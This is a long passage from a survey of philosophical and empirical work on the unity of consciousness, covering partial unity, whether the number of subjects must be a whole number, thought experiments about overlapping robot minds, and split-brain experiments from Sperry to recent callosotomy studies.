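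Schechter replied in 2014 that this objection would equally rule out two separate streams of consciousness in one patient. Nobody can imagine two streams from a single point of view, because no single point of view includes both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schechter thinks it unacceptable to reject every account except that of a single unified stream without looking at any evidence. We can imagine two streams one after the other, and we can imagine partial unity in the same way, first the taste with the bell and then the bell with the aeroplane.

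Schechter's reply seems to succeed. We can't imagine being a subject with two experiences that are not unified with each other, whether or not both are unified with a third. A critic might say that two streams are less puzzling than partial unity because we assign them to two subjects, each of which we can imagine separately. But we can also count two overlapping subjects in a case of partial unity, and if we assign two streams to one subject, that subject is just as hard to imagine as a partially unified one.

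Imagining the pairs in turn does not distinguish partial unity from duplication, in which there are two identical experiences of the bell, one unified with the taste and the other with the aeroplane. Duplication is compatible with transitivity, because no single experience links the taste to the aeroplane. Hurley objected that no objective fact could make something a case of partial unity. Schechter answered that with a better theory of consciousness, we might be able to count experiences, and that until we have one, the difficulty is just as serious for duplication. She also suggested that defenders of partial unity could adopt the rule that an animal never has two experiences with the same content at once.

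Vogel (2014), in *Counting Minds and Mental States*, tests this rule on the pushmi-pullyu, an animal from the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. Suppose both heads hear a lion roar. If the animal has two unconnected brains, there are surely two experiences of the roar. Vogel concludes that we need a neural or functional way of counting experiences, which would make the rule unnecessary. This conclusion is probably right, but it might help the defender of partial unity, because if a single process in a shared part of a brain produced the experience of the bell, we would need some reason to count that experience twice.

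Vogel also criticises counting by connected chains, since it could put two experiences in one subject even if dozens of links separated them. If we set a limit of three links, four experiences in a row would make one subject. If a fifth occurred at the end, the first and last would be four links apart, so the row would have to divide, with no good reason to divide it in one place rather than another. Transitivity with duplication avoids this problem by making each neighbouring pair a separate subject, so that each of the three experiences in the middle occurs twice.

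Schechter thinks partial unity is conceivable, but she rejects it for split-brain patients because of exclusivity, the principle that no experience belongs to more than one subject. If the experiences of the taste and the aeroplane belong to different subjects, each subject must have its own experience of the bell, so this is a case of duplication. Even if we accept exclusivity, the argument needs an independent reason to count two subjects. It could therefore show that a particular case involves duplication, but not that partial unity is impossible.

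### Counts that are not whole numbers

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that the number of subjects does not have to be a determinate whole number. They define a subject as a bundle of experiences picked out by "maximal" unity, so counting subjects means counting the largest fully unified sets of experiences. They chose this definition partly to make their own task harder, because people feel most strongly that the count must be a whole number when a subject is a bundle of experiences at a single moment. If subjects were instead bodies, some conjoined twins would already be difficult to count, and if subjects were persons who lasted through time, they could slowly merge or divide.

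Their main argument uses an example from Roelofs, in which someone joins two conscious brains one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. There are four possibilities:

1. The number of subjects is the same throughout.
2. There are never any subjects.
3. The number changes suddenly at some particular connection.
4. The number changes gradually.

Radical panpsychists, who think that every collection of things is conscious, can choose option 1, as Roelofs does. People who deny that conscious subjects exist can choose option 2. Everyone else has to choose between a sudden change and a gradual one. If the change were sudden, a single connection with almost no effect on how the brains worked would make the difference between two subjects and one. Anyone who thinks that subjects are always discrete must say that the change would be sudden in every possible series of this kind,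 because one gradual case would refute their view. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue in the same way about the change from no subject to one, as when an embryo develops into a newborn child.

The argument assumes that consciousness depends on the complex structure of brains and bodies, but not that it is physical. Its conclusion goes further than partial unity. Lockwood's patient might lose unity one pair of experiences at a time, but each pair could still suddenly stop being unified at a particular cut. To avoid all sudden changes, we would have to say that two experiences can be unified to some degree, or that there is sometimes no fact about whether they are unified.

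A count of subjects could be intermediate or indeterminate. An intermediate count is a definite number between whole numbers, such as exactly 0.3589, just as a glass can be exactly half full. A count is indeterminate if no fact settles which number is correct. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson illustrate intermediate counts with global workspace theory, according to which information is conscious when a brain makes it widely available to its other systems. Suppose that a workspace of size 1,000 produced no subjects and one of size 2,000 produced exactly one. If the number of subjects rose linearly, a workspace of size 1,500 would produce half a subject. But the number might follow some other curve, and it is not obvious what would make any particular fraction correct. They find that philosophers are more willing to accept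 indeterminacy than fractions of a subject, but they argue only that at least one of the two must be possible.

An obvious objection is that there is either something it is like to be a creature or nothing. However faint we imagine an experience to be, it is still an experience until it disappears. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that this way of imagining a borderline case is bound to fail, because we are trying to imagine one definite thing it is like to be the creature, and in a borderline case there isn't one. Similarly, when we try to imagine two experiences that are only partly unified, we imagine them either together, perhaps with one of them faint, or apart. A creature with neurons in its tentacles might be better at imagining partial unity, because its memories of partly unified experiences could themselves be partly unified.

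This is a good answer to an argument from what we can imagine. It is less effective against someone who thinks there is no third possibility besides "something" and "nothing". To convince that person, Schwitzgebel and Nelson have to rely on the argument from gradual change.

### Mostly overlapping minds

*Mostly Overlapping Minds* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) presents an example, suggested by Nelson, that assumes robots can be conscious. Two robots, A and B, do most of their thinking in a box that hovers between them, and the box is as closely connected to each robot as the parts of an ordinary mind are to one another. The box produces three experiences, β, γ and δ. Robot A's own processors add α, and robot B's add ε. So α, β, γ and δ are all unified, and so are β, γ, δ and ε, but α is not unified with ε. There are two minds if we count the largest fully unified sets, but only one if experiences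 linked by a chain of unified pairs belong to the same mind.

Someone who thinks there must be exactly two minds could say that the minds share β, γ and δ, which means giving up transitivity. Or each mind could have its own copies of these experiences. This preserves transitivity, but then the box produces two experiences of each kind, when the same processes would presumably have produced only one if the box had been connected to A alone.

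Schwitzgebel then adds a switch that turns off α and ε, making the robots' experiences exactly alike. He also describes a larger case with 200 robots, in which the box produces 999,999 experiences and each robot adds one of its own, such as a barely noticeable shape at the edge of its vision. If the robots share the experiences from the box, there are 1,000,199 experiences in total, and the switch removes 200 of them. If the minds then become one, a prankster could change the number of minds from 200 to one and back with almost no effect on what anyone experienced. If they don't become one, there are 200 minds with exactly the same experiences, so nothing in those experiences distinguishes one mind from another.

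Copying does not avoid the problem. There would be 200 million experiences before anyone touched the switch. Afterwards, either the 200 copies of each experience from the box would somehow become one, or a single box would go on producing 200 identical sets.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson themselves point out in their later paper that a sudden change from 200 minds to one is less mysterious if minds are just bundles of experiences. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} are definitely two sets, and nobody is puzzled that erasing the 1 and the 4 leaves one set, {2, 3}. On Schwitzgebel and Nelson's definition of a subject, the two robots would be exactly two subjects with the switch on and exactly one with it off.

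Schwitzgebel and Nelson resist counting subjects this way because of a case they call Massive Overlap, in which two alien brains share a million experiences, but a green dot appears in only one stream and a red dot only in the other. They think it would be wrong to call this two subjects, since the whole system would work almost exactly like one. They may be right, but then they are counting partly by how a system works and not just by which experiences are unified. They accept that their definition may need to change so that a subject requires only enough unity rather than complete unity.

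So whether overlap makes the count indeterminate depends on what we want to use the word "subject" for. Borderline unity is a more serious problem for whole-number counting. If there are only two experiences and no fact about whether they are unified, neither counting rule gives a definite answer.

### The case for discrete subjects

The best argument that subjects are always discrete starts from the claims that phenomenal unity is a fundamental feature of reality and that nothing fundamental can be vague. If both are true, there is always a fact about whether two experiences are unified. "Bald" is vague because nobody has decided how many hairs a bald man can have, but it is hard to believe that a decision about words could settle whether someone has two experiences together. Schwitzgebel and Nelson acknowledge that philosophers have defended both claims, but they point out that the argument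 rules out vague unity but not unity that comes in precise degrees. People who think unity depends on how information moves around a brain will probably deny that it is fundamental.

A believer in discrete subjects also has to explain what happens when surgeons divide a brain gradually. *Mind is uncountable*, a forum post, argues from the premise that tiny physical changes produce only tiny mental ones. Several readers rejected this premise because a neuron fires only when its input reaches a threshold. Someone could remove atoms from a neuron one at a time with no noticeable effect until one removal stopped it firing, which could have large consequences. The writer partly conceded the point, and added that brain imaging should be able to detect such a sudden change.

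*Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* explains that some versions of global workspace theory include a suitable threshold. They hold that information either "ignites", becoming available throughout the brain, or does not. If a brain has only one workspace, and everything in it can be combined, this threshold would explain why human experiences seem to come in definite, unified bundles.

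Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that most thresholds in nature are not perfectly sharp, and that even freezing water goes through intermediate states. Another problem is that ignition is a fact about particular brains. It could explain why human beings are easy to count, but a system with several partly overlapping workspaces might not be easy to count. Integrated information theory gives a whole number of subjects in every case, but only because one of its postulates rules out overlapping conscious systems.

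Schechter defends whole numbers of subjects more cautiously. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, she accepts that split-brain patients fall somewhere between an ordinary thinker and a perfect example of two thinkers in one body. But she suspects that we can't help assigning experiences to somebody. If we refuse to say how many minds a patient has, we may go on thinking of them as one mind or two without noticing. This is a good reason to state how we are counting, but it doesn't show that there is always a correct number.

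The view that subjects are discrete in every possible case requires that any state either is or isn't definitely an experience, and that any two experiences either are or aren't definitely unified, however small the physical differences between cases. It also requires either that unity is transitive (if A is unified with B, and B with C, then A is unified with C) or that there is a reason to prefer one rule for counting overlapping bundles of experiences. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's opposing view requires that consciousness and its unity depend on processes with borderline cases, and that at least some of these produce borderline cases of consciousness or unity, with no hidden threshold that would make each case definite.

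## Experiments on split-brain patients

Lockwood imagined surgeons cutting a patient's corpus callosum one fibre at a time. Since the 1940s, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum in real patients to treat epilepsy that drugs could not control. Psychologists have run careful experiments on these patients since the 1960s but still disagree about whether the patients' experiences are divided.

### The operation and the crossed wiring

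The corpus callosum contains at least 200 million nerve fibres. Cutting it, an operation called a callosotomy, makes it harder for a seizure to spread from one hemisphere to the other. *Surgical Aspects of Corpus Callosotomy* compares total and partial callosotomy. A total callosotomy controls seizures better, but surgeons sometimes cut only the front two-thirds in older patients. This spares the splenium, the rearmost part, and helps prevent a lasting disconnection between the hemispheres. In the weeks after surgery some patients barely speak or have a weak leg. These symptoms usually fade, but a few patients have an "alien hand" that moves outside their control.

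Even after a total callosotomy, the hemispheres remain connected through structures lower in the brain, and often through smaller bundles of fibres called commissures. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, point out that some of the best-known patients lost all their commissures and others only the corpus callosum, so "split-brain patients" differ in which connections they have left.

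The experiments depend on how nerves connect the eyes and hands to the two hemispheres. Everything a person sees to the left of the point they are looking at is in the left visual field. Both eyes send signals from this field to the right hemisphere, and signals from the right visual field to the left hemisphere. Each hand sends touch signals mainly to the opposite hemisphere, which also controls that hand's fine movements. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere. People don't notice this division in ordinary life because the corpus callosum quickly passes information between the hemispheres.

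### The classic procedure

Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga used this wiring to send information to one hemisphere at a time. A typical test goes like this:

1. The patient looks at a point in the middle of a screen.
2. The experimenter flashes a picture or word to the left or right of the point, too briefly for the patient to look towards it.
3. The patient says what appeared, or uses one hand to pick out a matching object.

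When a picture of a spoon appeared on the right, patients could name it or pick out a spoon with the right hand. When it appeared on the left, they typically said they had seen nothing, but could pick out a spoon with the left hand. Touch gave similar results. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, quotes an example from the psychologist Michael Miller. A patient who holds a comb in the left hand with closed eyes cannot name it, but will comb their hair if asked to use it.

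One well-known patient, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared in his left visual field, but could not explain why. Patients also had trouble saying whether two pictures were the same when one appeared in each visual field.

Success depended on the combination of visual field and response. Patients who were simply blind on the left would have failed with the left hand too, and patients who only had trouble finding words would have succeeded with the right hand. The results suggested two perceivers, one that could speak and use the right hand, and another that was mute and used the left.

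These tests directly show a failure of access unity, but phenomenal unity may not have failed. A patient might have experienced both visual fields together while information from the left field could not reach the speech system.

The same ambiguity affects a game that the researchers MacKay and MacKay taught Joe. They flashed a digit in his left visual field. He guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he said the right number. This looks like two agents talking to each other, but de Haan and colleagues suggest that Joe might have known the digit all along and found it hard to say, and that the game helped him say it.

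There were exceptions to the classic pattern from the start. Patients behaved normally in company and said they felt no different after surgery. Almost all those tested could combine some kinds of information from the two visual fields. For example, they could tell whether two tilted lines, one on each side, would meet if extended, and whether two dots flashed one after the other on opposite sides looked like a single moving dot. More recent work shows that patients can detect and locate a flash anywhere in view and report it with either hand or in words. De Haan and colleagues think that earlier patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw.

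### Pinto's experiments

According to a summary on OUPblog, earlier evidence for the classic pattern was mostly qualitative, and nobody had measured how much the type of response mattered. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) measured this in two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. Neuroskeptic, in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness?*, identifies them as DDC and DDV and notes that both had undergone surgery decades earlier.

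*Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks* (Jarrett, 2017) describes five experiments conducted over several years. The patients had to locate or identify shapes or pictures shown on one side of a screen, or compare two shown on opposite sides. They answered aloud, with the left hand, or with the right hand.

| Where the stimulus appears | Response | Classic account | Pinto and colleagues |
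|---|---|---|---|
| Left field | Left hand | Succeeds | Well above chance |
| Left field | Right hand or speech | Fails | Well above chance |
| Right field | Right hand or speech | Succeeds | Well above chance |
| Right field | Left hand | Fails | Well above chance |
| One in each field | Says whether they match | Fails | Fails |

The patients scored well above chance for location, orientation and identity, but they were not equally good at every task. De Haan and colleagues explain that one patient was much better at matching pictures to a sample when the sample appeared on the left, and much better at matching pictures to words when the pictures appeared on the right. We would expect this if each hemisphere processed the opposite side of the visual field and the left hemisphere was better with words. But the differences were the same whether the patient responded with the left hand, with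 the right hand or aloud. On the classic account, the advantage for pictures on the left should have disappeared when the patient responded with the right hand.

Correct answers can come from unconscious processing, so Pinto and colleagues also asked the patients how confident they were. The type of response made no difference even on high-confidence trials. This is good evidence that the patients were not guessing. It is weaker evidence that there was only one perceiver, because two perceivers could both have been confident if the information had reached both.

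Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides visual perception but doesn't create two conscious perceivers. In *The Split-Brain phenomenon revisited* (2017), Pinto, de Haan and Lamme describe a split-brain patient as a single conscious agent with split perception. De Haan and colleagues compare this possibility to watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture. One viewer experiences both but can't fit them together.

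The result for access unity is mixed. Each picture was available for every kind of response, but the two were not jointly available for comparison. We can't infer from this that they were experienced separately, any more than we can for the letters in Sperling's display. De Haan and colleagues give another example from healthy people. When someone follows several moving objects, each hemisphere independently tracks the ones on its own side, but the person still seems to experience them all together.

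The patients' own descriptions favour unity. They said they saw the whole visual field, felt and controlled their whole body, and had noticed no other conscious agent since the operation. Neuroskeptic suggests treating these reports with caution, which seems reasonable because the spoken answers might be the same even if there were a second subject that couldn't speak.

### Cross-cueing and other explanations

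Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) argue in *Unifying control over the body* that the results are compatible with two streams of consciousness. Their main explanation is cross-cueing, in which activity in one hemisphere causes a small bodily change that gives information to the other. For example, a picture on the left might cause an eye or face movement too small for an observer to notice, from which the speaking hemisphere could get the picture's location.

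A cue of this kind could easily convey an object's location, but much less easily its identity. Volz and colleagues say the experiments found this pattern when information had to cross between hemispheres, with the patient able to report where a stimulus was but not what it was. This doesn't fit well with the original paper, which reports that identification was well above chance for every type of response. Volz and colleagues also accept that patients gave accurate spoken answers about the left visual field in several of the experiments.

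Pinto's group replied that cross-cueing should take time, but the patients were not significantly slower to indicate a location by hand when the stimulus and the hand belonged to different hemispheres. Volz and colleagues answered that the patients had had many years to practise. Walking and driving require quick reactions to obstacles on either side, so the patients might have become very fast at using cues.

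This answer is plausible, but it makes cross-cueing difficult to rule out, because slow responses would count as evidence of cueing and fast ones could result from practice. Volz and colleagues suggest better tests, such as recording eye movements and muscle activity throughout the experiment.

There is good evidence that some patients use cues. In 1971, Gazzaniga and Hillyard flashed one of two numbers in the left visual field of patients LB and CC. Both could say which number it was, but took 200 to 300 milliseconds longer than when it appeared on the right. LB could also name any number from 2 to 9, taking steadily longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until a number "stood out". Volz and colleagues say it was unclear whether the signal that stopped the count passed through slight muscle movements or through connections deep in the brain.

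They offer two further explanations for Pinto's results. One is that crude information about location may cross through the midbrain, which the operation leaves intact. The other is that each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, so the right hemisphere might directly guide the right hand to point to something on the left.

Control of this kind can make the hemispheres seem to have combined information when they haven't. When patient JW saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But when he saw "hot" and "dog", it drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and never a hot dog.

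Cross-cueing might explain accurate speech about the left visual field, though control of the arm on the same side can't. Volz and colleagues complain that Pinto's group reported no reaction times for the experiments with spoken answers, where they would have been most useful. Each type of response therefore has at least one possible alternative explanation, though no single alternative explains all of them equally well.

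The explanations have different implications for the unity test. If the hemispheres communicate through movements of the face, they resemble Schechter's employees who share customers' emails, and this communication is no reason to think their experiences are unified. Connections deep in the brain are more like the corpus callosum and might unify experiences. If one hemisphere both receives the information and moves the hand, nothing has to pass between the hemispheres.

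Volz and colleagues also cite two experiments as positive evidence for two streams. In 1985, Holtzman and Gazzaniga found that split-brain patients could remember two sequences of patterns at once, one in each visual field, which healthy people could not do. In 1994, Luck and colleagues found that patients searched for a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two fields, while healthy people did not benefit. Pinto's group objected that healthy people do benefit from a divided display in some other experiments. Volz and colleagues replied that healthy people did not benefit in these two.

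Experiments on split-brain patients provide strong evidence that the hemispheres can process information independently. They provide weaker evidence for separate consciousness, since much independent processing in healthy brains is unconscious. Volz and colleagues add that the right hemisphere can match pictures with words and hold them in memory, and they find it hard to believe that it could do this without consciousness. They may be right, but the experiences that depend on the right hemisphere could still be unified with those that depend on the left.

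### Common ground in 2020

The review by de Haan and colleagues has twelve authors, including Pinto and Volz, who are on opposite sides of the dispute, and the philosophers Bayne and Schechter. They agree that split-brain patients' perception is largely divided and that their control of action seems unified under some conditions. They also agree that the evidence does not show whether a patient's consciousness is divided.

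They use "unified" to mean that all the experiences in a system belong to one subject, so they are asking directly how many subjects it has. This is the same as asking about phenomenal unity only if the unity test is correct.

*Visual integration across fixation* describes two later experiments in which DDC had to say whether two shapes were the same. The results suggested that DDC's automatic processing was divided between the visual fields, but processing seemed unified when the task required a deliberate approach. This fits the view of Pinto's group. But a deliberate approach may also give a patient more chances to use cues, as LB did when he counted.

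### New patients

Few split-brain patients were left to study by the time of Pinto's experiments, and Pinto said their numbers were falling rapidly (University of Amsterdam, *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness*, 2017). A new group of adults who had surgery in Germany has therefore been valuable. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025), Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested three patients with a complete callosotomy (NR, TJ and LJ) and one, BT, who still had about a centimetre of the splenium. BT's surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped when an artery became congested.

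The researchers used simple bedside tests. In one, patients looked at the experimenter's nose and said how many fingers the experimenter was holding up to one side. In another, the experimenter touched a finger on one of the patient's hands, out of sight, and the patient indicated the matching place on the same or the other hand. In a third, blindfolded patients named objects by touch. The table gives the number of correct answers out of total attempts.

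| Test | BT (splenium kept) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months since surgery | 70 or more | 6 | 34 | 26 |
| Fingers in right field | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | – |
| Fingers in left field | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | – |
| Touch, same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Touch, other hand | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
| Object in right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Object in left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

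Bekir and colleagues counted a patient as disconnected on a test if the patient did better than chance when one hemisphere could do the whole task but not when information had to cross between hemispheres. All three patients with a complete callosotomy showed this pattern.

TJ's results are the most convincing. She was right every time when she responded with the hand the experimenter had touched, but only 4 times out of 30 with the other hand. She said she felt nothing when holding an object in her left hand, though she could locate touches on that hand accurately. In another test, she struggled to arrange coloured blocks into patterns with her right hand and said something was wrong with her vision. She then made most of the patterns easily with her left hand.

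Some of the other results are much weaker. NR named three of five objects held in the left hand, and Bekir and colleagues put the chance of guessing each one at one in five. They count this as a failure because it narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.058), but with only five attempts, a patient could easily have some ability and still fall short of significance. NR also arranged the blocks equally well with either hand, perhaps because of regular practice with similar tasks.

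Bekir and colleagues conclude that their patients showed no sign of the unified control that Pinto's group reported. The touch test supports this conclusion, since it compares responses with different hands. The finger test doesn't, because patients only answered aloud, so their failures could be due to divided perception, and Pinto's group accepts that perception is divided. Bekir and colleagues themselves recommend adding left-hand responses.

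Some of these patients have since done a computerised version of Pinto's task with eye tracking. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Miller reported that they showed no indication of unified control. At the same symposium, de Haan presented the earlier Italian patients as evidence for the opposite view, though more cautiously than in 2017. He said that the operation "does not necessarily create" two conscious agents, whereas the 2017 paper said that it does not.

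Both sets of results could be accurate. The German patients with complete cuts took their bedside tests within three years of surgery, while DDC and DDV had lived with a divided corpus callosum for decades. DDC and DDV may have become better at cross-cueing, or their brains may have developed other ways to pass information between the hemispheres. They may also have differed from the German patients from the start. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to test the same people repeatedly over many years.

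### One centimetre of fibres

BT passed all the tests, which surprised Bekir and colleagues. The standard view is that different parts of the corpus callosum carry different kinds of information, with the splenium carrying mainly vision. They had therefore expected BT to pass the visual test and fail those that depended on touch or language.

One possible explanation is that BT's brain had reorganised itself in the six years since surgery. Earlier patients who had kept only the splenium did show some disconnection, but researchers tested them within about six months of surgery. Another is that there is a threshold number of fibres, and BT had just enough left. Bekir and colleagues cannot tell whether BT was ever disconnected, because nobody ran the tests soon after the operation. Fernandez reports that Miller's team has begun following patients over time, and that Miller suspects most of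 the reorganisation happens in the first year.

Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, looked at brain activity in the same group of patients. Petrova (2025) reports in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* that the team scanned six patients, four with complete cuts and two with partial ones, and compared them with 100 healthy adults. Of the two patients with partial cuts, one had about 62 per cent of the corpus callosum left, and the other, BT, had about 10 per cent.

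The participants rested in a scanner that measured changes in blood flow, which indicate changes in brain activity. Two regions are functionally connected if their activity rises and falls together. In the patients with complete cuts, the two hemispheres were much less functionally connected than in healthy people, and networks that normally cover both sides were mostly confined to one. The scans of the two patients with partial cuts looked almost the same as those of healthy people.

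Miller told Fernandez that this could be direct evidence that a person needs only a critical section at the back of the corpus callosum to have a unified conscious experience. At the 2026 symposium, the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued that BT's case also fits integrated information theory. But the scans measured correlations between brain regions, and the bedside tests measured whether information from one hemisphere could guide responses that depend on the other. To infer that BT's experiences were phenomenally unified, we must assume that phenomenal unity accompanies either those correlations or that use of information across hemispheres.

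In a follow-up study, *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) scanned eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, at rest and while they watched 15 minutes of film. The film increased the correlation between the hemispheres across many brain networks. Both hemispheres were receiving the same sights and sounds, so their activity could rise and fall together without direct communication. Correlation alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the hemispheres are communicating. Two strangers watching the same film in different cities might show some of the same correlation.

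This explanation applies less well to BT, whose hemispheres were correlated at rest and who could also use information from either side. It seems likely that BT's hemispheres really were communicating.

BT's case also bears on whether unity can change gradually. BT had lost 90 per cent of the corpus callosum but showed no disconnection on these tests, although we might expect at least a moderate one. This doesn't show that unity disappears suddenly when surgeons cut the last few fibres, because the patients differed in age, health and time since surgery as well as in how much of the corpus callosum remained, and nobody has tested one person at several stages of the operation. Even if a patient suddenly lost the ability to name objects in the left hand, the unity of their experiences might change more slowly, or not at all.

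### Asking each hemisphere separately

In all of these behavioural tests, both hemispheres may influence a single spoken answer or movement. To avoid this problem, De Haan and colleagues propose asking a patient to choose one of four options and indicate the choice by imagining something specific. Researchers could then try to read the choice from each hemisphere's activity separately. Repeated unrelated choices by the two hemispheres would be evidence against a single conscious agent.

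Matching choices would be less informative than unrelated ones, because two agents with the same memories and habits might often choose the same option, and information might still pass between them through deeper connections in the brain. Even if the choices were unrelated, researchers would need to show that each was conscious, because unconscious processes can run independently in a healthy brain.

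De Haan and colleagues also suggest looking for electrical signals associated with conscious perception. One such signal is the P300. In a 1990 experiment, Kutas and colleagues showed split-brain patients a target in one visual field or in both at once. The P300 was smaller when both fields contained a target, which suggests that the two hemispheres were not processing the targets completely independently. Researchers still dispute whether the P300 reflects conscious experience or something that happens afterwards, such as preparing to report it.

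*Splitting Mental Imagery* (Bekir, Santander and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the imagery test designed for split-brain patients. The researchers flashed a picture of a tennis racket or a house on one side of a screen for 120 milliseconds and asked people to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home. The test is meant to show whether a picture on one side can prompt the opposite hemisphere to carry out the task, and whether activity in the two hemispheres then matches. In 25 healthy people, the researchers found activity in the expected brain areas, though its strength varied from person to person.

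## From split-brain behaviour to a count of subjects

Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "key" to the left of the point a split-brain patient is looking at, and "ring" to the right. The patient says "ring", but picks out a key with the left hand, ignoring a keyring. Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, gives two explanations of results like this. The first is that information about "key" reached only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but usually not speech. The second is that the right hemisphere saw "key" and the left hemisphere saw "ring". The first is uncontroversial, but only the second mentions anything that sees, so it alone gives us subjects to count.

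To infer experiences from behaviour, we need what Bayne calls bridging principles, which link consciousness to what people can do. According to his 2010 chapter *How to Evaluate the Unity Thesis*, someone who thinks a patient's consciousness is divided must show first that the patient has both of the experiences in question, and then that they are not phenomenally unified.

### Showing that both experiences exist

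Bayne thinks many scientists are too strict in holding that only introspective reports can show what someone is conscious of. Infants and animals can't introspect, and even in experiments on adults, researchers usually ask whether a light was red, not whether the viewer had an experience of red. He also accepts intentional action as evidence. For example, we take a lioness to be conscious of the gazelle she is tracking, though she reports nothing.

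One objection is that unconscious processes guide a lot of behaviour. After carbon monoxide poisoning, a woman known as DF could post a letter through a slot but couldn't say which way the slot was turned. Bayne replies that such processes achieve little by themselves. DF could pick up a screwdriver, but she took hold of the wrong end because she didn't recognise it. He thinks the evidence for consciousness is best when a person can use the information in many ways, because we can then be more confident that the person acted, rather than just some mechanism inside them.

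The left hand's choice of a key meets this standard fairly well. The patient has to understand a word, work out what a key would feel like and find one among other objects. *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain* (Lövgren, 2025) contrasts this with blindsight, in which people correctly guess facts about things they say they cannot see. One thirsty blindsight patient could say where an object was but did not reach for it, even though it was a glass of water.

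So each hemisphere can probably support conscious experience, but the two may not do so at the same time. One of the main models of split-brain consciousness depends on this possibility.

### From failed access to failed unity

For the second half of the task, Bayne offers two principles about any pair of simultaneous, phenomenally unified experiences. Both hold only if other things are equal.

- Representational integration: the person can combine the contents of the two experiences, for example by seeing "key" and "ring" as "keyring".
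- Conjoint accessibility: the contents of both are available to the same systems, such as speech, memory and the control of each hand.

The patient in the example fails the tests of both representational integration and conjoint accessibility. The two patients whom Pinto's group tested fail only the test of representational integration, because they could use any kind of response for either side but could not compare the two sides. Their failure to compare gives us some reason to think that their experiences were disunified if we test for representational integration, but we have no such reason if we test for conjoint accessibility.

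Failed access is the main evidence for failed unity because a person's conscious states are normally all available for the same purposes, and exceptions need explaining. Bayne and Chalmers once suggested that split-brain patients lose only access unity, like the viewers who could not report all of Sperling's letters. *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (Bayne 2008) gives two reasons for doubting this. Sperling's viewers said that they had seen more than they could report, and split-brain patients do not. Overload cannot explain the patients' failure either, since saying "key" is no harder than saying "ring". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bayne also changed his mind because the debate may lose its empirical basis if we ignore failures of access. This concern gives us a reason to hope that access is a good guide to phenomenal unity, but it does not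 show that it is.

The inference can still fail for several reasons. One experience may be too complex for a system that can handle the other. An experience in a form suited to guiding movement may be of little use in reasoning. And someone may have the two experiences together but lack the concept needed to combine them. For example, a person who couldn't recognise elephants might see the front and back of one without seeing it as an elephant.

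Whether a failure of access suggests disunity also depends on how consciousness is organised. On what Bayne calls an imperial model, all conscious information is available from one central source, so a failure of access is evidence of disunity. On a federal model, consciousness depends on several specialised circuits. For example, pain might mainly drive us to avoid injury, and hunger to look for food. Experiences in different circuits could then be unified without being available for the same purposes. Bayne suspects that human consciousness is at least partly federal. The federal model is less helpful for explaining away the apparent disunity in the case of the key and the ring, because both are written words and presumably use the same circuits.

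A more serious difficulty is that a test may change what the person experiences. Bayne describes a patient who tended to miss things on the left and had to mark the midpoints of lines. The patient marked them too far to the right with the right hand, but not with the left. Perhaps preparing to move the left hand activated the right hemisphere and made the left side of the lines conscious. Similarly, a split-brain patient might be conscious of "ring" when asked to speak and "key" when asked to choose an object, but never of both at once.

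Evidence that two states are not unified can also weaken the case that they are conscious. The fewer systems both states are available to, the better the evidence that they are not unified. But if each state is available to only a few systems, we have less reason to think that either is conscious.

On both of Bayne's principles, unity implies access. We can therefore infer from a failure of access that experiences are not unified, but we can't infer from successful access that they are. To argue that a company's employees have unified experiences because they share information efficiently, one needs the converse principle, that access implies unity. There is good reason to doubt that principle, because employees can read the same emails, apparently without having unified experiences.

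### Two streams

On the two-stream model, each hemisphere supports its own set of unified experiences, and no experience in one set is unified with any in the other. The model explains why "key" and "ring" are available for different responses, and it fits the loss of the main connection between the hemispheres.

The biggest problem for the model is that patients combine more information than it predicts. Bayne describes a patient, NG, who could match patterns felt with her left hand to patterns in her right visual field, which requires information from both hemispheres, although she could not match patterns felt with her right hand to patterns in her left visual field. Emotions also seem to involve both hemispheres, probably through lower brain structures that surgeons leave intact. If a patient has a single experience of fear that is unified both with seeing "key" and with seeing "ring",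 then the two streams are not separate.

Defenders of the model can say that there are two experiences of fear, one in each stream. Bayne objects that we normally identify an experience by its content, subject and time, so one subject cannot have two experiences with the same content at once. He adds that introspection could never reveal which of two identical experiences was unified with a third. The first objection works only if the patient is one subject, which is what we want to find out. If there are two subjects, the usual rule allows two experiences of fear. Bayne openly assumes that there is one, and notes that most defenders of two streams agree.

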